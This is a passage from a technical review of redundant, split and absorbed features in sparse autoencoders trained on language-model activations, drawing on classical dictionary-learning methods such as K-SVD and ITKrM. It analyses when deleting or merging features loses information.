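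The argument depends on the penalty and on how similar the directions are. Suppose two features with unit-length directions both fire at strength $f$, which adds $2f$ to the L1 norm. Their combined output has length $f\sqrt{2 + 2s_{\text{dec}}}$, so a merged feature with a unit-length direction must fire at that strength to reproduce it.

| Pair of features | Extra L1, compared with one merged feature | Extra TopK places |
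|---|---|---|
| Same encoder, decoder cosine 0 | 41% | 1 |
| Same encoder, decoder cosine 0.7 | 8% | 1 |
| Same encoder, decoder cosine 0.9 | 3% | 1 |
| Same encoder, decoder cosine 1 | None | 1 |
| Same direction, never active together | None | None |

The L1 penalty's pressure to merge two features is thus weakest when they are most redundant. Zhang and Wang's argument holds for features that share an encoder but write different directions. It fails for exact duplicates under L1, unless the merged direction can grow to length 2 without being penalized, which most training methods prevent.

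Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, claims more broadly that L1 suppresses a redundant copy because the copy adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. But two exact duplicates that split one activation incur the same total penalty as a single copy, as the four-feature dictionary in the first section illustrated, so L1 doesn't remove either one.

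Oursland didn't test this claim. The paper's redundancy experiment used a model without a decoder, trained on images of handwritten digits, and added a penalty on correlations between activations. The penalty reduced the sum of squared correlations among 64 features from 1,875 to 29. The sum would be 4,032 if all the features were perfectly correlated. This result supports the correlation penalty but provides no evidence about L1.

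TopK treats exact duplicates differently from L1 because it limits the number of active features. Suppose $k$ is 2 and an input has length 4 along one direction and length 1 along a perpendicular one. If two identical features share the first direction, they fire at strength 2 each and no other feature can fire, which leaves a squared error of 1. A single feature would fire at strength 4 and let another feature represent the second direction, reducing the error to zero. Without the limit, L1 would be 5 in both cases (2 + 2 + 1 with the duplicate and 4 + 1 without it).

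Removing an exact duplicate can lower a TopK SAE's loss if another feature can make good use of the freed place among the k active features. Training won't necessarily find this improvement, because two features with identical weights get identical gradients and so stay identical until something else separates them.

Neither L1 nor TopK favours merging two features that share a direction but never fire together, so Zhang and Wang are right about this case.

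### Features that share a direction but fire separately

Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for features that write nearly the same direction on different inputs. They found an example in a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the language model Pythia-160M. One feature fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity between the two features was 0.74 for their decoder vectors and 0.21 for their encoder vectors.

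To compare the two features' effects, Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction, at the same strength, to the model's activations at the end of 18 short prompts, such as "The committee's primary", where neither feature was active on its own. Both raised the model's score for the next word "aim", by averages of 0.56 and 0.61. Across the prompts, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

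That cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because two lists of mostly positive numbers have a high cosine even if they are unrelated. The test also covers only one word, which the researchers had picked out in exploratory work. Their control is more convincing. When they added directions that had low similarity to the pair and came from features that fired about as often, the score rose by 0.47 less on average.

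This pair would probably look unrelated in a test that removes features instead of adding them. The features fired on 316 and 57 tokens, with only 7 in common. If each fired at a constant strength, their activation similarity would be $7/\sqrt{316 \times 57} = 0.05$, and in the linear case their effect similarity couldn't exceed that. The two features write nearly the same thing, but mostly on different tokens. Merging them would lose the distinction between "the" and a possessive.

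Zhang and Wang found that most feature pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 fired on overlapping sets of tokens. About 63% overlapped partly or almost completely, and in another 15.3% one feature fired mostly on a subset of the other's tokens. The remaining 21.5% fired on largely separate tokens. Only 2.6% to 3.8% of pairs met a stricter definition of sharding, which also required dissimilar encoder rows.

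Encoder rows within redundant pairs were also fairly similar. Their average cosine similarity was 0.43 among dominant features (the quarter with the largest average share of total activation) and 0.66 among the rest, compared with averages of 0.06 to 0.14 across all pairs. Sparsity evidently leaves many features similar to each other in both encoder and decoder, as one would expect from the arithmetic for L1.

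Dominant features also had more near-copies than the average active feature, 1.64 times as many in the median SAE. Pruning only rarely active features would leave these duplicates in place.

A practical search can start with decoder cosine, which takes little compute even for every pair, and then measure activation similarity for the pairs with high cosine. A pair that scores high on both is a good candidate for merging. If the directions match but the features rarely fire together, they may be parts of a split feature, and the researcher has to decide whether the difference in context matters. Effect tests are practical for the few pairs that remain, as long as the researcher measures both features at the same tokens.

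### Matching whole dictionaries

Pairwise thresholds handle split features badly. Suppose one SAE has a feature that another SAE splits in two. Both parts keep the original direction, but they fire on different inputs and carry 70% and 30% of the original's energy (its average squared activation). The activation similarity between each part and the original is the square root of its share, which gives 0.84 and 0.55. With a cutoff of 0.7, only the first part counts as a match, although the two together reproduce the original exactly.

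Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the cutoff by matching the whole dictionaries at once. Their method uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move a set of quantities from one group of places to another. Each feature gets a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy, $a_i$ in the first SAE and $b_j$ in the second. Moving weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ costs $c_{ij} = 2(1 - s_{ij})$ per unit, where $s_{ij}$ is usually activation similarity. The method finds the plan $P$ that minimises

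$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij} P_{ij} + \varepsilon\, D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b)$$

Row $i$ of $P$ must sum to $a_i$, and column $j$ must sum to $b_j$. The second term spreads the weight a little, which makes the best plan unique and easier to analyse. The sum $\sum c_{ij} P_{ij}$ measures how much the dictionaries differ, and $P_{ij}/a_i$ is the share of feature $i$ that the plan assigns to feature $j$. On its own, the split feature above has shares of 70% and 30%.

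Such a match can be closer in one direction than in the other. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 features on a small language model that writes children's stories. The plan assigned 98.75% of the weight of one feature, for words such as "mom" and "dad", to a similar feature in another SAE. This made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight, so the second feature also fired in ways the first didn't cover.

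The share of features that match across these SAEs depends heavily on the similarity measure. At a cutoff of 0.7, about 1% of features had a match in another SAE by decoder cosine, compared with about 30% by activation similarity. A reported percentage of shared features therefore means little unless the report also names the measure.

The method compares two dictionaries and won't find duplicates within one, because comparing an SAE with itself mostly matches each feature to itself. It is better suited to checking how well a pruned dictionary still covers the original, though the spreading term adds some mismatch even there. At the paper's main setting, the mismatch score was about 0.38 instead of zero for an SAE compared with itself, and about 1.03 for SAEs trained from different seeds.

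### Error bars and low-energy features

Similarities between features' activations are measured on a sample of text, so they have sampling error. Suvorikova and colleagues estimate this error by repeatedly resampling the text and recomputing the weights, costs and plan each time. They resample whole documents because tokens in the same document aren't independent. In a test on artificial data, their 95% intervals contained the true values 94.5% to 95.5% of the time.

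The intervals can fail when a few rare documents matter a lot. Suvorikova and colleagues construct an example in which one feature has two possible counterparts. All three fire at strength 1 on every document, except that the second counterpart fires at strength 31 on one document in 1,000. The first counterpart's true share is 34%, but 37% of samples of 1,000 documents contain none of the documents on which the second fires strongly. In those samples, the estimate is exactly 50% with an interval of zero width, because resampling only redraws documents already in the sample. Features that look dead in a small sample present the same problem.

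These intervals also treat the trained SAEs as fixed, so a narrow interval for two particular SAEs is weak evidence of what another training run would produce. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared how much five SAEs disagreed on two kinds of story, the standard error from training seeds was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents.

Low-energy features, which fire rarely or weakly, account for a disproportionate share of the disagreement between SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs for each of six combinations of language model and dictionary size (3,072 or 6,144 features). The lowest-energy features, which carried 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost, the measure of disagreement. The highest-energy features, which carried 50% of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29%. Per unit of energy, the low-energy group contributed at least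 4.8 times as much disagreement as the high-energy group. The paper gives no error bars for these shares, and similarities between rare features are the hardest to estimate.

This contrasts with the weight-pruning study by Borobia and colleagues, in which the rarest features matched best. Those features may have matched only because they had hardly changed from a shared initialization. The contrast fits that suspicion, since Suvorikova and colleagues used a different seed for each SAE, but the two studies also measured similarity differently.

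A poor match across seeds is not enough reason to delete a low-energy feature. The feature could be an accident of training, but each SAE might also have learned a different selection from a large number of real but rare concepts.

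## How did classical dictionary learning handle unused and near-identical atoms?

Classical algorithms usually kept the dictionary the same size by replacing an unused atom (a dictionary entry), or one of two near-identical atoms, with a new one, often copied from badly represented data. Later work found that duplicates often appear alongside an atom that mixes two true ones, so deleting a duplicate can leave the mixed atom in place. That finding probably matters for SAEs too, but several classical repairs rely on recomputing every coefficient from scratch, which an SAE doesn't do.

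### K-SVD

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, introduced a popular algorithm for learning dictionaries from signals such as small image patches. Let the columns of $\mathbf{Y}$ be $N$ signals with $n$ entries each, let the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ be $M$ atoms of length one, and let $\mathbf{X}$ hold the coefficients. K-SVD tries to minimise

$$\lVert \mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{D}\mathbf{X} \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero coefficients per signal}$$

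by alternating between two steps:

1. **Sparse coding.** With the dictionary fixed, find up to $k$ atoms and their coefficients for each signal. Finding the best set is computationally infeasible, so K-SVD uses an approximate method. A common choice is orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time according to how well they match the remaining error.
2. **Dictionary update.** Take each atom in turn, along with the signals that use it. Subtract what the other atoms contribute to those signals, and find the one direction, with its coefficients, that best fits the remainder. A singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the answer.

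If no signal uses an atom, the step that updates the atoms has nothing to fit, much as a dead SAE feature gets no gradient. Aharon and colleagues therefore replaced any atom with too few uses, relative to the numbers of atoms and signals. They replaced it with the signal that the dictionary represented worst, scaled to length one. If the absolute dot product of two atoms exceeded a threshold, they treated the atoms as near-copies and replaced one of them in the same way.

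In classical dictionary learning, part of the justification for replacing little-used atoms was the assumption that all atoms are equally important. This assumption is doubtful for language models, where some useful features fire thousands of times more often than others.

### Does replacement reduce the error?

Irofti's workshop paper *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning* (*ITWIST'16*, 2016) compared four ways of handling unused atoms. The first left them alone, and the second replaced them with random directions. The other two replaced them with the worst-represented signals, either as the dictionary update reached each unused atom or all together after the update. The data were 2,048 image patches of 64 pixels, each represented by up to 8 atoms. The table gives the root mean square error for 512 atoms after 50 iterations, averaged over 10 runs.

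| Algorithm | No replacement | Random | Worst signal, during update | Worst signal, after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD | 0.0257 | 0.0177 | 0.0123 | 0.0110 |
| NSGK | 0.0168 | 0.0168 | 0.0180 | 0.0121 |

Replacing unused atoms after the update cut K-SVD's error by 57%. Two related algorithms had errors within 2% of K-SVD's. NSGK, a variant with a different update rule, did slightly worse with replacement during the update than with no replacement.

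Irofti also found that once an atom stopped being used, it was never used again. Deleting such atoms would therefore save storage without affecting the approximation, but would give up the improvement from replacing them. Increasing the dictionary from 128 to 512 atoms lowered K-SVD's error by 43% when unused atoms were replaced after the update, but by only 13% without replacement.

These errors probably overstate the benefit, because Irofti measured them on the same patches that trained the dictionary. With 512 atoms there were only four patches per atom, so copying badly represented patches into the dictionary could reduce the error partly by memorising them.

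### Limiting how similar atoms can be

The self-coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its atoms:

$$\mu(\mathbf{D}) = \max_{i \neq j} \lvert \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j \rvert$$

A low $\mu$ makes sparse coding more reliable. If a signal is an exact combination of fewer than $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$ atoms, standard methods are guaranteed to find the right ones. For $\mu = 0.9$, the guarantee covers only signals made from a single atom.

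In *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence*, Sigg, Dikk and Buhmann (2012) explain why K-SVD's replacement rule can't enforce a limit on $\mu$. A badly represented signal is probably unlike the atoms in the dictionary, but two such signals may be very similar to each other. For example, if the dictionary lacks an atom for vertical edges, the worst-represented patches may all contain vertical edges. Replacing two atoms with two of these patches would create two new, nearly identical atoms.

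Another method, INK-SVD, takes each pair of atoms whose similarity is above the limit and rotates them apart until it is below. But moving an atom away from one neighbour can bring it closer to another, so the method has to keep cycling through the pairs. Sigg and colleagues tested it on speech, with 1,000 atoms in 160 dimensions. No dictionary of that size can have a self-coherence below 0.072. With a limit of 0.1, INK-SVD didn't finish within 24 hours on a desktop processor.

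Their own method adjusts all the atoms together, by adding a penalty to the dictionary update:

$$\min_{\mathbf{D}} \; \lVert \mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{D}\mathbf{X} \rVert_F^2 + \gamma\, \lVert \mathbf{D}^\top \mathbf{D} - \mathbf{I} \rVert_F^2$$

For atoms of length one, the second term is the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs, with each pair counted twice. Raising $\gamma$ spreads the atoms out but makes the fit somewhat worse. On test recordings, this was the only one of the three methods that consistently improved the trade-off between error and the number of atoms used. Tightening K-SVD's similarity threshold made its results worse.

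Despite the paper's title, the penalty doesn't strictly bound the self-coherence, because it controls a sum instead of a maximum. In the speech dictionary the sum can't fall below about 5,250, and an exact duplicate pair contributes only 2. The penalty is also weak for near-identical atoms. The squared cosine of two atoms at an angle $\theta$ falls at the rate $\sin 2\theta$ as they separate, and this rate is greatest at 45 degrees and zero for exact duplicates. So the penalty is better at preventing duplicates from forming than at separating them afterwards.

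### Duplicates that hide a missing atom

Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, studied what goes wrong when the ITKrM algorithm fails to recover a dictionary known to have generated the data. For each signal, ITKrM selects the $k$ atoms with the largest absolute dot products in one pass. A TopK SAE selects features in nearly the same way if its encoder is a copy of its decoder. ITKrM then fits the coefficients by least squares and moves each atom towards the signals that use it.

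Schnass generated signals from 48 atoms in 32 dimensions, with two atoms per signal and some noise, and ran ITKrM from 10 random starting points. It recovered 46 atoms in four runs and 44 in the other six. In every run, for every two missing atoms, the learned dictionary contained one true atom twice and one equal mixture of the two missing atoms.

To see why training stays there, let $\mathbf{t}_1$, $\mathbf{t}_2$ and $\mathbf{t}_3$ be perpendicular true atoms. Suppose two learned atoms equal $\mathbf{t}_1$ and a third is the mixture $(\mathbf{t}_2 + \mathbf{t}_3)/\sqrt{2}$.

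- A signal containing $\mathbf{t}_2$ selects the mixture, since their cosine is 0.71 and nothing else is close. This signal pulls the mixture towards $\mathbf{t}_2$, but signals containing $\mathbf{t}_3$ pull it equally hard the other way, so it stays in the middle.
- A signal containing $\mathbf{t}_1$ tends to select both copies, which can crowd out another atom that the signal needs. The error from the missing atom is as likely to be positive as negative, so its effect on the copies averages out.
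- A signal containing $\mathbf{t}_2 - \mathbf{t}_3$ is perpendicular to the mixture and could pull one of the copies away from $\mathbf{t}_1$. But only 1 signal in 2,256 contains these two atoms with opposite signs, compared with 1 in 24 that contains $\mathbf{t}_1$.

Schnass sketched a proof that such dictionaries are stable. In the revised version, Pali and Schnass (2023) say only that stable solutions of this kind "seem" to exist, and they leave the full proof to later work. They do prove that one iteration brings the learned dictionary closer to the true one if the learned atoms are sufficiently dissimilar and spread out, and each clearly matches a different true atom. The proof covers a single iteration, so it doesn't guarantee that training reaches the true dictionary.

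The problem seems to start when two learned atoms move toward the same true atom, which leaves another true atom without a match. The learned atom closest to the unmatched one then shifts toward it and becomes a mixture of true atoms. A similarity check between learned atoms can miss this at first, because two learned atoms can each have a cosine of 0.71 with the same true atom and still be perpendicular to each other.

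In these experiments the dictionary had exactly as many atoms as the data needed, so the duplicates were not surplus. Deleting one would have left the mixture in place, with no spare atom to help split it.

### Learning a replacement from the errors

A random replacement for the duplicate rarely helps, because in high dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to the signals and so is hardly ever used to represent them. Pali and Schnass argue that using the largest error is little better when the data are noisy, since the largest errors tend to be outliers or pure noise. This seems to conflict with Irofti's results, but Irofti measured training error on image patches without added noise, whereas Pali and Schnass wanted to recover true atoms. Pali and Schnass also didn't test replacing the duplicate with the worst-represented signal.

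They instead look for a pattern in the errors. When a signal contains $\mathbf{t}_2$ or $\mathbf{t}_3$ alone, the mixture leaves an error of about $\pm(\mathbf{t}_2 - \mathbf{t}_3)/2$, and most of the errors that aren't noise have this form. The method keeps a few candidate atoms, assigns each error to the candidate it matches best, and updates each candidate to the signed average direction of its errors. One candidate soon approaches $(\mathbf{t}_2 - \mathbf{t}_3)/\sqrt{2}$. After this candidate replaces the duplicate, it competes with the mixture for the same signals, and any small imbalance grows until one represents $\mathbf{t}_2$ and the other $\mathbf{t}_3$.

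AuxK also learns from reconstruction errors, but it uses only features that are already dead, whereas ITKrM frees a place by removing a duplicate.

### Delete, merge or add

Before inserting a candidate, the algorithm has to reduce the two near-copies to one atom. Let $v_i$ be the number of signals that select atom $i$, and let $h$ be the sign of $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$. Schnass tested three rules, each followed by rescaling to length one:

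$$\text{delete:}\quad \mathbf{d}_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases}\mathbf{d}_i & \text{if } v_i \ge v_j\\ \mathbf{d}_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\text{merge:}\quad \mathbf{d}_{\text{new}} \propto v_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + h\,v_j\,\mathbf{d}_j \qquad\qquad \text{add:}\quad \mathbf{d}_{\text{new}} \propto \mathbf{d}_i + h\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

"Add" here means summing the two vectors with equal weight, not enlarging the dictionary. The sign $h$ is needed because classical coefficients can be negative, so an atom and its opposite are interchangeable.

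The best rule depends on whether one atom is more accurate than the other. In this two-dimensional example, the true atom is (1, 0). The last three columns give the new atom's cosine similarity to the true atom.

| Pair of learned atoms | Delete | Merge | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), used 900 times, and (0.8, 0.6), used 100 times | 1 | 0.998 | 0.949 |
| (0.95, 0.31) and (0.95, −0.31), used 500 times each | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

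Merging does well in both cases, because the more accurate atom should be selected more often and so gets more weight.

The algorithm merges the most similar pair of atoms in the dictionary into one, which frees a place. It then discards candidate replacements that are too similar to other atoms and puts the most useful remaining candidate in the free place. A candidate's usefulness is the number of errors that it matches better than it would match random noise. The algorithm repeats these steps until no pair exceeds the similarity threshold or no candidates are left.

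Schnass tested this on 192 random atoms in 128 dimensions. Each signal combined six atoms with noise, except for 5% of the signals, which were pure noise. A true atom counted as recovered if a learned atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with it. After 100 iterations, ITKrM missed about 1% of the atoms without replacement and about 0.1% with random replacement. Replacement with learned candidates recovered every atom within 55 iterations at all three similarity thresholds (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), and the choice between delete, merge and add made little difference.

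No atom went unused in these runs, so duplicates were the only problem. Irofti's dictionaries had many unused atoms, perhaps because there were so few signals per atom. Schnass used 120,000 new signals in each iteration, or 625 per atom.

### Learning the dictionary size

Replacement works only if the dictionary has the right number of atoms. If it has one too few, at least one learned atom has to be a mixture. With one too many, the extra atom is best used to represent a mixture of two true atoms that often occur together. This extra atom has a cosine of at least 0.71 with each of them, and it makes the learned versions of both less accurate by taking some of their signals. A threshold of 0.7 would detect it, but replacing it would only add another useless atom.

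Schnass's adaptive version therefore separates pruning from adding, so the dictionary can grow or shrink. It merges pairs of atoms with a similarity above 0.7, deletes atoms that are used too rarely, and adds any candidate that matches enough errors and isn't too similar to an existing atom. It also learns the number of atoms used per signal, starting from one and changing it by at most one per iteration.

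Noise makes it harder to identify unused atoms, because even a random direction gets selected by mistake now and then. The algorithm therefore counts a use as reliable only if the atom's coefficient $x_i$ is large enough:

$$x_i^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}} \rVert^2 + 2 \ln(2N/R)\, \lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}{n}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the signal's reconstruction, $\mathbf{r}$ is the remaining error, and $R$ is the number of reliable uses that an atom needs. The algorithm deletes an atom only if the atom had fewer than $R$ reliable uses in each of the last several iterations (five in the main tests). New atoms are exempt for the same period because they need time to settle.

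In tests with the same 192 atoms, Schnass started from 128, 192 or 512 atoms and set $R$ to $n$, $n \ln n$ or $2n \ln n$, which are 128, 621 and 1,242 for $n = 128$.

- With an average of six atoms per signal, the algorithm always recovered all 192. It kept extra atoms only at the lowest $R$.
- With an average of ten, it never recovered the full dictionary at the lowest $R$. Starting from 512 atoms, it ended with about 1.5 times too many and recovered only about half of the true ones, though almost all the rest had a match with a cosine above 0.98. Full recovery required a higher $R$.
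- With exactly one atom per signal and too few atoms at the start, it failed badly. A mixture of two overlapping atoms always matches their signals better than the candidate that would help to separate them, so no signal selects the candidate.

On real images, the final size depended little on the starting size but heavily on $R$. For patches from a standard test photograph of a mandrill, doubling $R$ from 266 to 532 reduced the dictionary from about 106 atoms to 54 and barely raised the approximation error. The method can therefore find the right size when the data come from a fixed set of equally common atoms, but on natural data the size mostly reflects how rare an atom the researcher is willing to keep.

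### What carries over to SAEs

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input. An SAE computes its activations in one pass through a learned encoder, an approach that *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls amortised inference. This is faster but less accurate. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites a proof that a simple SAE encoder can't always recover the right features even when sparse coding can. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap in accuracy disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough.

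In the four-feature dictionary from the first section, deleting one of the duplicates was safe only if the other fired twice as strongly. Sparse coding would make that adjustment by itself, but an SAE's encoder would not. The classical rules for combining atoms give an SAE only a new decoder direction, so the encoder row and bias must be fitted separately to make the combined feature fire on the right inputs at the right strength. SAE resampling sets all three because a replacement feature needs them too.

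Using the absolute dot product to find duplicates shouldn't carry over to SAEs. It would wrongly merge features with opposite directions, which represent different things, like the paired dense features in Gemma 2 2B.

The minimum number of uses doesn't transfer directly either. For activations with 2,304 entries, $n \ln n$ is about 17,800. That many uses over a billion tokens is a firing rate of about 18 in a million, or 18 times the cutoff Ge and colleagues used. A cutoff this high may be reasonable for estimating a direction accurately, but it would delete many rare features.

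The link between duplicate and missing atoms is the most useful idea to apply to SAEs, because it depends mainly on how atoms compete for signals. The stuck SAE that Tang and colleagues describe has a similar fault, but with a dead feature instead of a duplicate. A researcher who finds duplicates in an SAE should therefore look for structure in its reconstruction errors before reducing the number of features. Researchers can also count how often each feature fires and give new features time to settle before judging them, whatever encoder they use.

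Duplicate atoms can also form without a fixed encoder. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) made K-SVD fast enough to run on 2.6 million activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B. A run with 4,096 atoms took about 8 minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days or more for the original algorithm. The results were competitive with SAEs on most of the six measures, although the atoms were harder to interpret. The dictionaries also contained a noticeable group of atoms with a cosine similarity of almost 1 to another atom, even though the algorithm recomputed every coefficient at each step.

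Training nested groups of atoms, as in a Matryoshka SAE, reduced the similarity between atoms and made them easier to interpret. But nobody knows the true atoms of a language model, so near-identical atoms could be surplus or a sign that other atoms each mix several true ones. Replacing one atom in each near-identical pair with a candidate learned from the reconstruction errors would help distinguish these cases. If some atoms are mixtures, they should split into more specific ones, and the error on new text should fall.

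## How does entanglement change what deletion and merging do?

When two features overlap, the effect of deleting one depends on whether the other is kept. If two features fire together, deleting either one may do little damage even when deleting both does a lot. Two features that never fire together may have almost the same direction, but merging them may fail because a single encoder may be unable to fire on both sets of inputs. Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to a feature's meaning, because a feature for one word can hold general information about that word that no other feature supplies.

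### The cost of deletion

Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the error that the SAE leaves on an input. Deleting feature $j$ removes $f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$ from the reconstruction, so the error becomes $\mathbf{r} + f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$. For directions of length one, the mean squared error changes by

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{r} + f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}[f_j^2] + 2\,\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbb{E}[f_j\,\mathbf{r}]$$

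If the decoder is the best least-squares fit to the activations, the gradient for $\mathbf{d}_j$, $-2\,\mathbb{E}[f_j\,\mathbf{r}]$, is zero and the last term vanishes. Deleting the feature therefore increases the mean squared reconstruction error by $\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]$, the feature's mean squared activation.

Real SAEs differ slightly from this. An L1 penalty shrinks activations, which leaves a component along each feature's direction in the error. If training has found the best scale for the feature under the penalty, deleting it raises the squared error by $\mathbb{E}[f_j^2] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_j]$. In a TopK SAE, another feature can become active in place of the deleted one, so the increase in error can differ from the formula.

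By this measure, deleting a rare feature does little damage. The damage is 0.0001 for a feature that fires at strength 10 once in a million tokens, the same as for one that fires at strength 0.1 on 1% of tokens.

Deleting two features adds a cross term:

$$\text{cost}(i, j) = \mathbb{E}[f_i^2] + \mathbb{E}[f_j^2] + 2\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$$

The cross term is zero if the directions are perpendicular or if the features never fire together. Otherwise, the error added by deleting both features is not the sum of the errors added by deleting each one alone.

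Suppose two features always fire together at strength 1 and have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Deleting either one alone adds a squared error of 1 per firing. Deleting both adds 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, almost twice the sum of the separate errors. But if we delete one and raise the other's strength to 1.9, the squared error is 3.8 − 1.9² = 0.19.

This saving depends on both the direction and the firing pattern. If we delete feature $j$ and multiply feature $i$'s activations by the best constant, the cost is

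$$\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\big(1 - s_{\text{dec}}^2\, s_{\text{act}}^2\big)$$

where $s_{\text{dec}}$ and $s_{\text{act}}$ are the decoder cosine and activation similarity from the section on duplicates. Both have to be high for one feature to stand in for the other. Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and possessives have similar directions but rarely fire together, so rescaling would recover only about 0.1% of the cost.

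Ranking features by the error each would add if deleted alone can therefore select the wrong ones to delete. Suppose a dictionary has two exact copies that fire together at strength 1 and an unrelated feature that fires equally often at strength 1.5. Deleting either copy alone adds 1 to the squared error, while deleting the unrelated feature adds 2.25. A rule that starts with the smallest increases removes both copies, which adds 4 in total. Deleting one feature at a time and refitting the rest before choosing the next avoids this mistake. After the first copy is deleted, refitting raises the second copy's strength to 2, so deleting it would add 4 and it moves to the bottom of the deletion list.

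### The cost of merging

Now suppose the two features never fire together, and each fires equally often at strength 1. The best single replacement points halfway between them. If their cosine is $c$, the squared cosine between this direction and either original is $(1+c)/2$. Even at the best strength, each firing leaves a squared error of

$$1 - \frac{1+c}{2} = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

This is 0.05 at a cosine of 0.9, 0.15 at 0.7 and 0.5 for perpendicular directions.

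The table compares the options for a cosine of 0.9. Each entry is the squared error added over one firing of each feature.

| Change | Always fire together | Never fire together |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one | 1 | 1 |
| Delete one and rescale the other | 0.19 | 1 |
| Delete both | 3.8 | 2 |
| Merge into the best single direction | 0 | 0.1 |

Merging loses nothing in the first case because the two features always add the same vector, and one feature can point in that direction. In the second case, rescaling the surviving feature can't help because it doesn't activate on the deleted feature's inputs.

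When one feature is much more common, the best merged direction lies close to it, and most of the error falls on the rarer feature. One of Zhang and Wang's two features fired about 5.5 times as often as the other. If we assume that every firing has the same strength and ignore the few shared tokens, the best merged direction leaves a squared error of about 0.01 per firing of the common feature and 0.37 per firing of the rare one. The average across all firings is 0.06, which greatly understates the error for the rare feature.

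### Why one encoder may not fire in both places

These merging calculations assume that the new feature fires on both sets of inputs, at the right strength, and nowhere else. But a ReLU feature fires only on inputs that lie on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one ReLU feature can fire on exactly a given set of inputs only if the set's convex hull doesn't touch the convex hull of the remaining inputs. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them.

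Merging can break this condition even if each original feature satisfied it. Suppose a merged feature should fire at strength 1 on inputs $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$, and a third input lies halfway between them. The pre-activation on the third input is the average of the other two, so the feature also fires there at strength 1. If other features already reconstruct that input well, the unwanted firing adds about 1 to its squared error, which is 20 times the 0.05 that the formula gives for a cosine of 0.9. Raising the threshold enough to prevent this firing also silences the feature on at least one of $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$.

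Testing a merged encoder on too few tokens can hide its errors. In $n$ dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to $n+1$ points in general position into any two groups. For Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, a merged encoder fitted to 2,000 tokens could fire correctly on all of them and still fire in the wrong places on new text.

TopK encoders are less constrained, because a stronger feature can push the merged one out of the top $k$ on the inputs in between. Another option is to keep both encoder rows and have them share one decoder direction. This removes only about a quarter of the pair's parameters, but it preserves the difference in when the two features fire.

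### Feature splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how broad features split into narrower ones, using a task with clear right answers. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read that letter from the model's activations. They then looked for SAE features that also identified the first letter.

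In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, two features matched the probe for L, one firing on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that begin with a capital. To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers on one feature, then two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

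Whether the two L features are redundant depends on what is being studied. One "starts with L" feature is enough for studying spelling, so the two can be merged, but the distinction between them may be useful for studying how the model handles names and sentence openings. Deleting either feature is bad for both purposes, because the remaining one doesn't fire on the deleted one's tokens.

Sparsity can also favour the opposite arrangement, in which one broad feature replaces several narrow ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, derives a threshold for this under an L0 penalty. Suppose $k$ related concepts are active together, and each adds a shared direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$ that belongs to it alone. Giving each concept its own feature costs $k\lambda$ in penalty. A single shared feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

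$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two concepts and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. So the training penalty partly determines whether a dictionary contains the family or its members.

### Feature absorption

Absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one, is harder to detect because the general feature still appears to track its concept.

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in another Gemma Scope SAE. Feature 6510 fired on most tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on " short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but the feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

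They tested whether the model used this information by removing each active feature and measuring how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. On " short", removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they first took the S direction out of feature 1085. Deleting this feature because "short" is a trivial concept would therefore also delete the model's information about how the word begins.

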